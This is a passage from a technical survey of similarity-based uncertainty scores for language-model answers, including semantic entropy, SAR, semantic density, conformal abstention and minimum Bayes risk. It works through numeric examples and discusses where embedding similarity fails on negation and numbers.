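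The equivalence shows what $\tau$ does. At $\tau = 1$, two answers with $f = 0$ still get a similarity of $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, relative to identical answers. The table gives $H_Z$ for several values of $\tau$, with $f = 0.8$ between "1912" and "April 1912" and $f = 0$ between wholly different answers:

| $\tau$ | $Z$ when $f = 0.8$ | $Z$ when $f = 0$ | Titanic | Two incompatible years, 5 and 5 | Ten wholly different answers |
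|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.829 | 0.693 | 2.302 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.390 | 0.566 | 1.506 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.224 | 0.380 | 0.841 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.026 | 0.049 | 0.090 |

At $\tau = 0.1$, a similarity of 0.8 hardly counts, and the Titanic question again scores above the evenly split one, as it does under strict clustering. If $\tau$ shrinks further, only answers with $f = 1$ count as the same, and the Titanic score approaches 0.943. If $\tau$ is large, the exponential and the logarithm are nearly linear over the relevant range, and Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy approaches the average dissimilarity divided by $\tau$, so it ranks questions as the degree score does.

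Nguyen and colleagues argue that graph methods are sensitive to odd answers because they simply add up similarities. The Titanic example gives this argument little support. At $\tau = 1$, the "1913" answer contributes 38% of $H_Z$, compared with 35% of the degree score. A logarithm penalises an isolated answer more than a plain average does, though a larger $\tau$ reduces the penalty.

The raw score is also hard to interpret because it varies with the number of answers $n$ even when they are all identical. At $\tau = 1$, ten identical answers score $-3.30$ and five score $-2.61$. Adding $\ln n + 1/\tau$ brings both to 0.

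### Sharing probability between answers

The token-probability version of Nguyen's score uses probability only as a weight. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) instead lets similar answers add to each other's probability. Its method, SAR, first adjusts the probability of each answer, because a language model may assign low probability to a word that hardly matters. Deleting "The" from "The Titanic sank in 1912" changes almost nothing, for example, while deleting "1912" removes the answer.

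To measure this, SAR deletes one token $z_i$ at a time from the answer $s$ and compares the shortened text with the full one, using a model $g$ that returns a similarity between 0 and 1. The token's relevance is

$$R(z_i) = 1 - |g(x \cup s,\; x \cup s \setminus \{z_i\})|$$

where $x$ is the question. Dividing each relevance by the total gives weights $w_i$ that sum to 1, and the adjusted probability of the answer is

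$$p'(s) = \exp\!\left( \sum_i w_i \ln p(z_i \mid z_{<i}, x) \right)$$

Suppose the answer is "In 1912", with a negative log-probability of 1.0 for "In" and 0.2 for "1912". The plain average is 0.6. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the average falls to 0.28, because most of the uncertainty was about how to begin the sentence.

In its second step, SAR raises the probability of each answer according to the similar answers around it. With $K$ sampled answers, the score is

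$$SAR = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ln \left( p'(s_j) + \frac{1}{t} \sum_{k \neq j} g(s_j, s_k)\, p'(s_k) \right)$$

If $t = 1$ and the answers are all different, the bracket for an answer is its own probability plus each other answer's probability multiplied by its similarity to that answer. This is $(Zp)_j$ again. For one copy each of "1912", "April 1912" and "1913", with adjusted probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and the usual similarities, the brackets are 0.82, 0.80 and 0.10, and the score is 0.91. If similar answers did not share probability, the score would be 1.30.

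But Duan and colleagues set $t$ to 0.001, which multiplies the contribution of the other answers by a thousand. An answer's own probability then hardly matters unless no other answer resembles it. The brackets become 320.5, 400.4 and 0.1, and their negative logarithms are $-5.77$, $-5.99$ and 2.30. The gap between "1913" and the others grows from about 2 to about 8, but only because its similarity to them is exactly 0. If the similarity were 0.01, its term would be about $-2.2$. Small differences between low similarities can therefore change SAR a lot, even though they may be mostly noise in the similarity model.

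Repeated answers also count each time they appear, so the bracket can exceed 1 even when $t = 1$. The result is then not strictly an entropy, though it can still rank questions.

### Scoring one answer instead of the question

The average similarity in these scores describes a single answer, as a degree does in a graph, and can be used on its own. Meister, Giulianelli and Pimentel (2024), in *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory*, call $-\ln (Zp)_i$ similarity-adjusted surprisal and use it to study how long people spend reading a word. For the Titanic answers, it is 0.20 for "1912", 0.22 for "April 1912" and 2.30 for "1913". The average of these values, weighted by the answers' shares, is the question's score, 0.419.

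Semantic Density is designed for single answers. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, treat answers as points in a space of meanings and estimate how much probability lies near the answer that the model actually gave. For an answer $y^*$ and distinct reference answers $y_1, \dots, y_M$ from the same model, the score is

$$SD(y^*) = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, K(y^*, y_i)}{\sum_i p_i}, \qquad K = \max(0,\, 1 - d^2)$$

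Each $p_i$ is the probability of a reference answer, adjusted for length. The squared distance $d^2$ comes from the NLI model's probabilities of contradiction and neutral:

$$d^2 = P(\text{contradiction}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(\text{neutral})$$

A contradiction predicted with probability 1 gives a distance of 1 and adds nothing to the density. Since the three probabilities sum to 1, $K$ is the probability of entailment plus half the probability of neutral. If the model gives "1912" and "April 1912" an entailment probability of 0.6 and a neutral probability of 0.4, their similarity is 0.8. With adjusted probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the densities of the three Titanic answers are 0.82, 0.80 and 0.10, the same values of $(Zp)_i$ as before.

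A high density indicates confidence, the opposite of a high uncertainty score. The scored answer doesn't have to be one of the references. For example, if a user receives "June 1912", which has a similarity of 0.8 to "1912" and 0 to the other two, its density is 0.40.

Because neutral pairs get half credit, a model that produces ten unrelated answers scores as slightly more confident in each of them than a model that has narrowed the answer down to two incompatible years. Ten equally likely answers that are all neutral towards one another each get a density of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55. When a model is split evenly between two incompatible years, each year gets 0.50.

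A system deciding whether to attempt a question needs a question-level score, such as the spread of all the answers, but checking a particular reply or choosing among several requires a score for each answer. In tests, a question-level score is at a disadvantage if researchers grade all ten samples for each question, because it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same value. This disadvantage disappears if they grade only one answer per question, sampled at low temperature.

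Cheng and Vlachos used both kinds of score to predict the quality of one chosen translation. With tuned powers, the surprisal of that translation had rank correlations with quality of 0.436, 0.648 and 0.623 for German, Estonian and Nepali. The entropy of the whole sample, which is a score for the source sentence, did slightly better, with correlations of 0.487, 0.655 and 0.676. This may be because the chosen translation came from a search for likely translations, so it was rarely an outlier, and the main differences were between easy and hard sentences.

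### Answers that belong partly to several clusters

Another way to use graded similarity is to keep clusters but let each answer belong to all of them to some degree. Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, do this with embeddings. They sample ten answers at temperature 0.3 and repeatedly merge the closest groups until the average cosine distance between groups, one minus the cosine, exceeds 0.35. Each cluster then has a centre $c_k$, the average of its members' vectors. The membership of answer $i$, with vector $v_i$, in cluster $k$ is

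$$a_{ik} = \frac{1 + \cos(v_i, c_k)}{2}, \qquad s_{ik} = \frac{a_{ik}}{\sum_l a_{il}}$$

Each cluster's weight is the average of $s_{ik}$ over the answers. The base score $u$ is the entropy of these weights divided by $\ln K$, where $K$ is the number of clusters. If there is only one cluster, $u$ is 0.

The memberships are very soft. When no cosine is negative, every $a_{ik}$ lies between 0.5 and 1. With two clusters, no answer can then belong more than two thirds to either one, so neither cluster can have a weight above two thirds, and the base score is at least 0.918 out of a possible 1. Suppose the two Titanic clusters have centres with a cosine of 0.6 and every answer lies at its own centre. The clusters of nine and one get weights of 0.54 and 0.46, and the score is 0.994. A five-to-five split scores 1. The base score jumps from 0 to at least 0.918 when a second cluster appears, but it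 hardly distinguishes a nine-to-one split from an even one.

In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a model names Sydney nine times and Canberra once as the capital of Australia, and the cluster weights are 0.87 and 0.13. If each answer lies at its cluster's centre, their formulas produce these weights only when the cosine between the two answers is about $-0.92$, which means their vectors point in nearly opposite directions. Cheng and Vlachos found that negative cosines are rare in practice.

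The method then raises the base score when the clusters look unreliable. Five features, each between 0 and 1, go into an average $B$:

- the base score itself;
- the distance between the largest cluster's most representative answer and its centre;
- the spread of answers within that cluster;
- a penalty if that cluster has few members;
- a penalty if the base score is far below a reference value.

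The adjustment multiplies the odds of uncertainty, $u/(1-u)$, by a factor $\lambda$ between 1 and 2:

$$\lambda = \frac{2}{2 - B}, \qquad \hat u = \frac{\lambda u}{1 + (\lambda - 1)u}$$

The last feature is meant to catch overconfidence. But if all ten answers fall into one cluster, $u$ and $\hat u$ are both 0, whatever the features are. So the adjustment can't flag a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, which is the clearest case of overconfidence.

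In tests, the adjustment raised AUROC from the base score's 0.77 to 0.88 on trivia questions, from 0.75 to 0.87 on questions in a conversation and from 0.76 to 0.84 on search questions. Most of the method's advantage therefore seems to come from the extra features rather than the soft memberships. An answer also counted as correct if its embedding was close enough to the reference answer's, so the embeddings influenced both the score and the labels.

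Soft membership smooths only the steps after clustering, so the method still needs a hard cut-off to group answers into clusters by meaning. When Karimi and colleagues varied this cut-off, AUROC was 0.72 at a distance of 0.10, 0.83 at 0.35 and 0.65 at 0.70.

### What the acceptance threshold guarantees

This score comes with a rule for deciding when to answer, which the other scores here lack. Karimi and colleagues use conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from past cases with known outcomes. They take 1,200 questions per dataset, label the answer the model would return as right or wrong, and keep the scores of the questions it got right. For a tolerance $\alpha$ of 0.1, they set the threshold so that 90% of these scores are at or below it. The system answers a new question if $\hat u$ is at or below the threshold and declines otherwise.

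The gap in the base score affects the choice of threshold. If no cosines are negative and at least 90% of the correctly answered questions have a single cluster, the threshold is 0, and the system answers only when all ten samples fall into one cluster. If fewer than 90% do, the threshold is much higher, and the system may also answer many questions with several clusters.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Questions drawn independently from the same source satisfy this, but a threshold set on trivia questions has no guarantee for medical ones. The method must also compute the score for the new question exactly as it did for the calibration questions.

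Under these assumptions, the theorem states that

$$P(\text{answer accepted} \mid \text{answer correct}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The theorem limits how often the system withholds a correct answer. It doesn't imply the guarantee described in the paper's abstract, that the error rate among accepted answers stays below the chosen tolerance. If a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly and $\alpha = 0.1$, the system should accept at least about 450 of the correct answers. If it accepted 450 correct answers and all 500 wrong ones, the theorem would still hold, but 53% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

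In the experiments, the error rate among accepted answers stayed below the tolerance, at 4.4% for $\alpha = 0.05$, 8.8% for 0.10 and 17.8% for 0.20. But those rates depend on how often the model is right and how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, so a weaker model could exceed the tolerance with the same procedure. The calibration uses only the scores of correct answers, and a limit on accepted errors would also have to account for the scores of wrong answers.

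## Similarity as a measure of how costly an error is

A similarity of 0.8 between "1912" and "April 1912" gives the Titanic question a sensible score, but so far the 0.8 has only been assumed. Decision theory offers a way to choose the number, which is to treat two answers as more similar the less harm it does to give one when the other is right. Leaving out the month does no harm if the user only wants the year, but it does if they are filling in a form that asks for the month.

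### The expected loss of the best answer

Let $L(y, y')$ be the loss from giving answer $y$ when $y'$ is right. The system doesn't know which answer is right, so it uses the model's own distribution over answers as its best guess. The expected loss of $y$, which statisticians call its Bayes risk, is then

$$R(y) = \sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\, L(y, y')$$

The best answer is the one with the lowest expected loss, and that lowest value, the minimum Bayes risk, is the uncertainty score:

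$$U(x) = \min_{y \in A} R(y)$$

Here $A$ is the set of answers that the system could give, often just the sampled ones. For the Titanic answers (five of "1912", four of "April 1912" and one of "1913"), the expected losses depend on how the user values the month:

| If "1912" and "April 1912" | Answer "1912" | Answer "April 1912" | Answer "1913" |
|---|---|---|---|
| count as different | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
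| count as the same | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| earn 0.8 credit for each other | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The 0.18 is 0.4 × 0.2 for the missing month plus 0.1 × 1 for the wrong year. "1912" is the best or joint best answer in every row, so the uncertainty is 0.50, 0.10 or 0.18, depending on the row.

Researchers in machine translation have long chosen outputs this way. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) calls it a popular alternative to picking the most probable output, because a model's probabilities don't reliably match what people prefer. Researchers usually measure benefit with a program that scores how similar two sentences are.

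Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, apply the same idea to uncertainty in free-form text. They assume a similarity measure that represents how useful a response is when another response is correct, and define uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that any available answer can achieve. Earlier methods summarised a similarity matrix in many different ways. Wang and Holmes argue that their approach removes this choice, because the loss and the set of available answers determine the formula.

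Their approach also handles optional details, which inflate semantic entropy. If a model's sampled responses all give the same answer but include different supporting facts, a loss that depends only on the answer makes the uncertainty zero.

### A loss of 0 or 1

Suppose an answer costs 0 if it has the right meaning and 1 otherwise. The expected loss of an answer is then the probability of all the clusters it doesn't belong to. The best choice is any member of the largest cluster, which gives

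$$U(x) = 1 - \max_i P(C_i \mid x)$$

So using this loss brings back hard clusters, but it doesn't produce semantic entropy. When ten answers split evenly between two meanings, the least expected loss is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.693. When one meaning appears five times and five others appear once each, the least expected loss is still 0.5, but the entropy is 1.498. A user who receives only one answer has the same chance of getting a wrong one in both cases.

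Under strict clustering, the Titanic question has a minimum expected loss of 0.5, the same as a question whose sampled answers split evenly between two incompatible years. Semantic entropy scored the Titanic question well above the even split. That part of the misranking therefore came from the entropy formula, not the clusters.

Entropy corresponds to a different loss. Suppose the system reports a probability $q(C)$ for every meaning $C$ instead of giving one answer, and its loss is $-\ln q(C)$ when $C$ turns out to be the right meaning. The expected loss is the entropy of the model's distribution over meanings plus a term that is positive unless $q$ equals that distribution. The lowest possible expected loss is therefore the semantic entropy, which suits a system that reports probabilities for all the meanings.

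Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter draw the same contrast between the two losses in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) and call the zero-one version for meanings "maximum cluster probability". With a perfect equivalence test and accurate model probabilities, a system would need only the size of the largest cluster to rank questions by their chance of error. In practice neither condition holds, so graded scores can still help.

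### A loss that falls with similarity

If the loss is $1 - s(y, y')$, where $s$ is a similarity between 0 and 1, the expected loss becomes

$$R(y) = 1 - \sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\, s(y, y')$$

This is one minus the answer's average similarity to the sample. For "1912", it is 1 − 0.82, or 0.18. Similarity-sensitive entropy uses the same averages but takes their logarithms.

The degree score is the expected loss when the system returns a randomly chosen sample instead of the best one. For the Titanic answers, this is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.90, or 0.26. Wang and Holmes point out this connection and conclude that the uncertainty score should match the way a system picks its answer.

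In this formula, a similarity of 0.8 can mean either that "1912" earns 80% of the credit when "April 1912" is right, or that there is an 80% chance the user would accept "1912" fully and a 20% chance the user would reject it. In the second case, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50, which is again 0.18. Graded similarity can therefore make sense even when every answer is either right or wrong, provided the similarity is a good estimate of the chance that two answers count as the same.

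Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, let the best answer be one that the model never wrote. They first convert each response into a form that suits the task, such as a category, a list or an embedding. Suppose the loss is one minus the cosine, and $\mu$ is the average of the embeddings, each scaled to length 1. Then the best vector points in the direction of $\mu$, and its expected loss is $1 - \lVert \mu \rVert$. With cosines equal to the usual Titanic similarities, this is $1 - \sqrt{0.74}$, or 0.14. It is lower than 0.18 because the average vector lies between the sampled answers. But the system can't achieve this lower loss if no text has that vector.

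For questions with several answers, Tomov and colleagues count one unit of loss for every item that a list wrongly includes or leaves out. The list with the lowest expected loss contains each item that appears in at least half of the samples. This works for a question such as which oceans border the United States, where a complete answer needs both the Atlantic and the Pacific, but it works badly when details are optional. In the earlier example with three optional true details, the expected loss is 1.5, the highest possible for three items, even though every version is correct. A loss that ignored omitted details would avoid this.

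### Whether the expected loss matches the actual loss

These scores all rely on the model's own distribution, so, like semantic entropy, they miss errors that the model repeats every time. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) examine the underlying assumption that agreement among a model's answers indicates confidence in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*.

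Tomov and colleagues prove a limited guarantee for questions with one correct answer $y^*$. If the loss is symmetric, $R(y^*)$ is the average loss between $y^*$ and the model's sampled answers. Since $U(x)$ is the smallest value of $R$ over all possible answers, it can't exceed $R(y^*)$. A high score therefore guarantees that the model's answers are, on average, far from the correct one. The result gives no guarantee when the score is low. A high score also doesn't mean that the returned answer is wrong. For example, a model evenly split between 1912 and 1913 has a score of 0.5, but the system may still return the correct year.

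An expected loss has a practical advantage over an entropy because researchers can check it against the actual loss. If the scores are accurate, questions with a score of 0.18 should have an average loss of 0.18. Wang and Holmes group questions by score, compare each group's average score with its average actual loss, and average the gaps. When the loss is always 0 or 1, the result is the usual expected calibration error.

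Wang and Holmes tested this on 1,000 questions from each of five datasets, with ten samples per question. They used GPT-4o mini's rating of how consistent two answers were as the similarity. Earlier research had found that the calibration error of token probabilities rose by 0.1 to 0.2 after instruction tuning. With Llama 3.1 70B, Wang and Holmes found a much smaller rise in the error of their expected loss, except on TruthfulQA, a dataset that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

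The expected loss was also better calibrated than the models' own stated confidence, again except on TruthfulQA. But only the expected loss used the rating that also determined the actual loss, and Wang and Holmes acknowledge that this gave it an advantage. They also say that other scores may do better on a particular task, especially if the model is badly calibrated.

Their second experiment shows how the choice of loss affects which differences between outputs count. They translated English sentences into Kurdish and Tamil with four example translations in the prompt, and could send difficult sentences to a version that had 128 examples and used more compute. The loss was based on chrF, a measure of overlapping character sequences, so it penalised differences in wording as well as meaning.

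Giving the model extra examples for the sentences with the highest expected loss was not always better than choosing sentences at random, probably because examples can't remove free variation in wording. Wang and Holmes therefore used translations the model made itself to estimate how much the expected loss would fall if the model saw four more examples. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, choosing sentences by this reduction was consistently better than choosing at random.

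### A score from one answer

Aichberger and colleagues apply the zero-one loss to exact strings, so that any difference in wording counts as an error. The least expected loss is then one minus the probability of the most likely string. Finding that string exactly would be too expensive, as *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) also notes. They therefore use greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, and score the resulting answer by its negative log-probability:

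$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_t \ln \max_{y_t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Greedy decoding can miss the most likely string. Suppose an opening with probability 0.6 has two equally likely continuations, so each full string has probability 0.3. Another opening with probability 0.4 has only one continuation, so its full string has probability 0.4, but greedy decoding would never choose it. In simulations with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and four-token answers, greedy decoding still usually came close to the true maximum, while estimates of entropy stayed noisy even with several samples.

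The researchers compared this score with five entropy scores that used ten samples each. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on three datasets, asking for either short phrases or full sentences. The single-answer score had an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.707 for discrete semantic entropy, the best of the entropy scores. The single-answer score came first in 10 of 12 settings with short phrases but in only 3 of 6 with full sentences.

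One would expect this pattern from a loss that penalises wording, since full sentences leave more room for paraphrase. But the score's two largest leads also came on full sentences, so wording can't be the whole explanation. The comparison included no graded scores, and Aichberger and colleagues left maximum cluster probability for future work. Estimating that probability takes several samples, so it would lose the saving in computation.

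### Combining similarity with the model's confidence

An average over similarities uses the sampled texts but ignores the probability that the model gave to the answer it returned. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiply the two. For a returned answer $y_*$ and $M$ samples $y_i$, their score is

$$U(y_* \mid x) = u(y_* \mid x) \cdot \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \bigl(1 - s(y_*, y_i)\bigr)$$

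The first factor, $u$, measures the model's lack of confidence in the returned answer, for example by the answer's negative log-probability. If the system returns "1912" with probability 0.5, $u$ is 0.693 and the score is 0.693 × 0.18, or about 0.125. The score is low if either factor is low.

Vashurin and colleagues derive this product from a loss of $u(y \mid x)(1 - s(y, y'))$. The formula is valid, but it is an odd measure of an error's harm, because a wrong year harms the user equally however confident the model was. The case for multiplying is therefore mainly experimental.

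They tested it with base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B, using greedy answers. The table gives PRR up to 50% rejection, averaged here over the three models:

| Score | Question answering | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.406 | 0.339 | 0.068 |
| Degree score for the answer | 0.437 | 0.320 | 0.140 |
| SAR | 0.452 | 0.449 | 0.105 |
| Average dissimilarity to the returned answer | 0.467 | 0.410 | 0.100 |
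| Probability of the returned answer | 0.453 | 0.379 | 0.272 |
| Product of the last two | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.322 |

The product did better than either of its factors in all nine combinations of model and task, but the results have no error bars, so small differences may be due to chance. The advantage also depends on which answer the system returns. When it returned the most probable of several samples, the product did worse than dissimilarity alone on question answering for all three models, scoring 0.484 to 0.529 against 0.535 to 0.626. A version of the product based on perplexity, which adjusts for length, did better than both.

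The summarisation results are a problem for the idea that graded quality calls for graded similarity. A summary can be partly good, yet dissimilarity alone had a PRR of only 0.024 with Llama and 0.051 with Mistral, though it reached 0.226 with Falcon. The similarity probably measured the wrong loss. Vashurin and colleagues graded each summary by how well the source document supported it, but their uncertainty score compared the summaries with each other. Accurate summaries can differ because they pick out different points, and similar summaries can share a false claim.

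They also tried AlignScore, which graded the summaries, as the similarity function. On summarisation, this raised the PRR of the combined scores in eight of nine pairings of model and confidence measure, but by at most 0.045. Some of this gain may come from using AlignScore both to compute the scores and to grade the summaries. On translation, AlignScore did worse than the original similarity function in every pairing, so the best similarity function depends on the task.

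Vashurin and colleagues can also avoid the extra samples by training a small network to predict the average dissimilarity from the model's internal activations. They train it on questions without known answers. Replacing the sampled value with this prediction lowered the average PRR of the product by less than 0.02 on each task.

### When a near miss is as bad as any other error

A generic similarity measure can badly understate how serious an error in a drug dose is. Suppose a model answers "5 mg" six times and "50 mg" four times, and an embedding model gives the two answers a similarity of 0.9. The expected loss of answering "5 mg" is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, far below the 0.18 for the Titanic question. If every wrong dose counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.4. Vashurin and colleagues warn that generic similarity measures can miss subtle errors in tasks that need precise reasoning.

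The direction of an error can matter too. Suppose the model instead answers "50 mg" six times and "5 mg" four times, and that too high a dose has a loss of 10 while too low a dose has a loss of 1. Answering "50 mg" has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4, while answering "5 mg" has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the less common answer is now better. A symmetric similarity can't represent this difference because it assigns the same loss to both errors.

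If asking a pharmacist has a loss of 0.3 on the same scale, the system should ask, since even its best answer has an expected loss of 0.6. The system can compare an expected loss directly with the loss from declining to answer, whereas an entropy needs a separately chosen threshold. But the comparison is only as good as the loss function and the model's probabilities.

In many applications, nobody has specified the loss. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) notes that it is often hard to define how useful one output is when another is right, and that the best decision under one measure of usefulness may not be the best under another. A general-purpose assistant may get the Titanic question from a child who wants the year and from a historian who wants the full date. Its developers could compute the expected loss for several plausible users. If passing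 the question to a person has a loss of 0.3, the system should answer when the expected loss of answering is 0.10 or 0.18 but not when it is 0.50, so it would need to find out whether the user wants the month.

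## What the similarity number measures

Once developers know whether the user wants the year or the full date, they still need a program to compute the similarity. Liang and colleagues point out that the rule that decides which outputs share a meaning comes from outside the language model, usually from an NLI classifier, an embedding model or another language model acting as a judge. The Titanic calculations are based on the assumption that this program gives "1912" and "1913" a similarity of 0.

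Suppose instead that an embedding model rates "1913" as 0.9 similar to the other answers, because the texts look so alike, while "1912" and "April 1912" keep their similarity of 0.8. The average similarities to the sample are then 0.91 for "1912", 0.89 for "April 1912" and 0.91 for "1913", so similarity-sensitive entropy is

$$-(0.5 \ln 0.91 + 0.4 \ln 0.89 + 0.1 \ln 0.91) \approx 0.103$$

This is far below the 0.325 that correct hard clusters give. The wrong answer now looks as typical of the sample as the most common right one. The evenly split question is affected even more:

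| Similarity between different years | Titanic | Two incompatible years, 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.419 | 0.693 |
| 0.45 | 0.208 | 0.322 |
| 0.9 | 0.103 | 0.051 |

In the last row, a model that splits its answers evenly between two years is scored as more certain than one that gives the right year nine times out of ten. This reversal happens once the similarity between different years exceeds about 0.75. Von Neumann entropy also reverses the ranking. At a similarity of 0.9, it is 0.350 for the Titanic question and 0.199 for the even split.

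A comparison function can compress the scale or get the order wrong, and a compressed scale is easier to repair. If the function gives compatible answers 0.98 and incompatible ones 0.90, raising every similarity to a high power would spread the values out. In the example above, the order is wrong, since the function scores "1913" as closer to "1912" than "April 1912" is. No rescaling that preserves the order can correct that, and neither can hard clustering, because any cut-off low enough to match "April 1912" with "1912" also matches "1913" with "1912".

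### When only the key fact changes

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi tested common comparison functions for this problem in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. They built pairs of answers to questions people had typed into a search engine, so they knew whether the answers in each pair agreed on the fact asked for.

The first test paired correct answers with altered versions in which a language model had replaced the key fact and kept the rest of the sentence. One correct answer was that Charles Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* and published it in 1859, and the altered version replaced Darwin with Alfred Wallace. A general-purpose sentence encoder gave these pairs an average similarity of 0.91.

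The second test used the language model's internal states, which some methods use as ready-made embeddings. Hoche and colleagues looked for pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, in which both answers ended in the same four words, such as "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and "Jack Nicholson played the role in the film". The last-token states of these pairs had an average similarity of 0.87.

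The other two tests used answers that agreed. In the first, an NLI model compared the shortest correct answer to each question with the longest, for example "Charles Darwin" with a full sentence that also gave the year of publication. The average entailment probability over both directions was only 0.29. The scores were no higher in the second test, which compared a full sentence with the name or phrase that the dataset listed as the answer.

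| Pair of answers | Same fact? | Off-the-shelf similarity | After the researchers' training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | No | 0.91 (sentence encoder) | 0.45 |
| Right and wrong answers with the same ending | No | 0.87 (internal states) | 0.35 |
| Shortest and longest correct answers | Yes | 0.29 (NLI) | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare reference answer | Yes | 0.27 (NLI), 0.36 (sentence encoder) | 0.57 |

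The sentence encoder gave an average similarity of 0.91 to answers that disagree and 0.36 to answers that agree, although answers that agree should score higher. It apparently responded more to wording and length than to the fact. A similarity of 0.9 between "1912" and "1913" is therefore plausible, at least when the years appear in otherwise identical sentences.

The result for NLI is harder to interpret. If the longer answer adds a fact, a perfect classifier would find entailment in only one direction, so the average over both directions would be 0.5. Hoche and colleagues also don't report the NLI model's scores for contradictory pairs. If those were close to 0, a score of 0.29 would still be enough to tell the two kinds of pair apart. The pairs were also extreme, since each combined the shortest and longest of 20 answers generated without a length limit. On ordinary short answers, manual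 checks had found NLI judgements right more than 90% of the time.

*Revisiting NLI* (2025) avoids the length problem when grading answers by checking only whether the model's answer entails the reference answer, so extra detail doesn't lower the score. Two sampled answers have no natural direction for this check, because neither is the reference. A program could take the larger of the two entailment probabilities, but then "1912" would match both "April 1912" and "June 1912", as it does under the looser test.

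### Negation and numbers

General-purpose embeddings have trouble with facts partly because of what their designers optimised them for. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces the problem to researchers' usual definition of semantic similarity, which depends mostly on topic and leaves out negation, so a sentence and its denial count as similar because they are about the same thing.

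*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence about research grants with two edited versions. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, but negating the sentence gave 0.98. This example covers only one sentence and one embedding model.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested the effect of wording more systematically. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it by changing most of the words, so a simple comparison confuses meaning with word overlap. He wrote 80 pairs in which overlap and meaning varied separately, and tested nine encoder configurations. Scores from all nine tracked word overlap almost perfectly. With overlap held constant, the probability that a pair with the same meaning scored higher than a pair with opposite meanings ranged from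 0.44 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Some encoders' scores do therefore reflect reversals, although the sample is small and comes from one author.

Text vectors may encode negation even when it has little effect on their cosine similarity. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" moved the text vectors in a fairly consistent direction in encoders that place texts and images in the same space. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), fine-tuning an encoder on synthetic examples improved its handling of negation without much loss on general tasks.

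Numbers matter more for the Titanic question. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the answers were that Alice owned a 20% stake or a 5% stake. A model passed if its embedding of the question was closer to the right answer than to the wrong one. Average accuracy was 54%, barely better than guessing.

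Accuracy also depended on how the number was written. It averaged 62% for numbers such as 0.5 and exactly 50% for four-digit whole numbers, which is how years are usually written. The best of the 13 models reached only 52% on four-digit numbers. Embedding models built from large language models scored 56% overall, compared with 51% for smaller encoders.

This test is harder than comparing two sampled answers, because an embedding has to reflect that 20 is more than 15, while uncertainty estimation only requires it to distinguish 20 from 5. Deng and colleagues also left out questions about dates. Their results show that embeddings represent the sizes of numbers poorly, but not what similarity score a given model would assign to "1912" and "1913".

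### Training an encoder on right and wrong answers

Hoche and colleagues tried to correct the order of the similarities by training an encoder. The encoder reads the question together with one answer and produces a vector, and the similarity of two answers is the cosine between their vectors.

The training examples came from a language model's own mistakes:

1. Llama 3.1 8B answered each of 3,160 questions ten times.
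2. Another language model compared every answer with the reference and labelled it right or wrong.
3. The researchers kept the 1,720 questions that had at least two right answers and one wrong one.
4. For each of these, they drew two right answers, $a$ and $p$, and one wrong answer, $n$.
5. They trained the encoder to bring the right answers together and push the wrong one away.

The training loss for each group of three is

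$$\max\bigl(0,\; \cos(a, n) - \cos(a, p) + 0.2\bigr)$$

Suppose $a$ is "1912", $p$ is "April 1912" and $n$ is "1913", with misleading cosines of 0.8 between $a$ and $p$ and 0.9 between $a$ and $n$. The loss is 0.9 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.3. It falls to 0 once the cosine between $a$ and $p$ is at least 0.2 higher than the cosine between $a$ and $n$. Training therefore targets the order of the similarities and doesn't require contradictory answers to have a similarity of 0.

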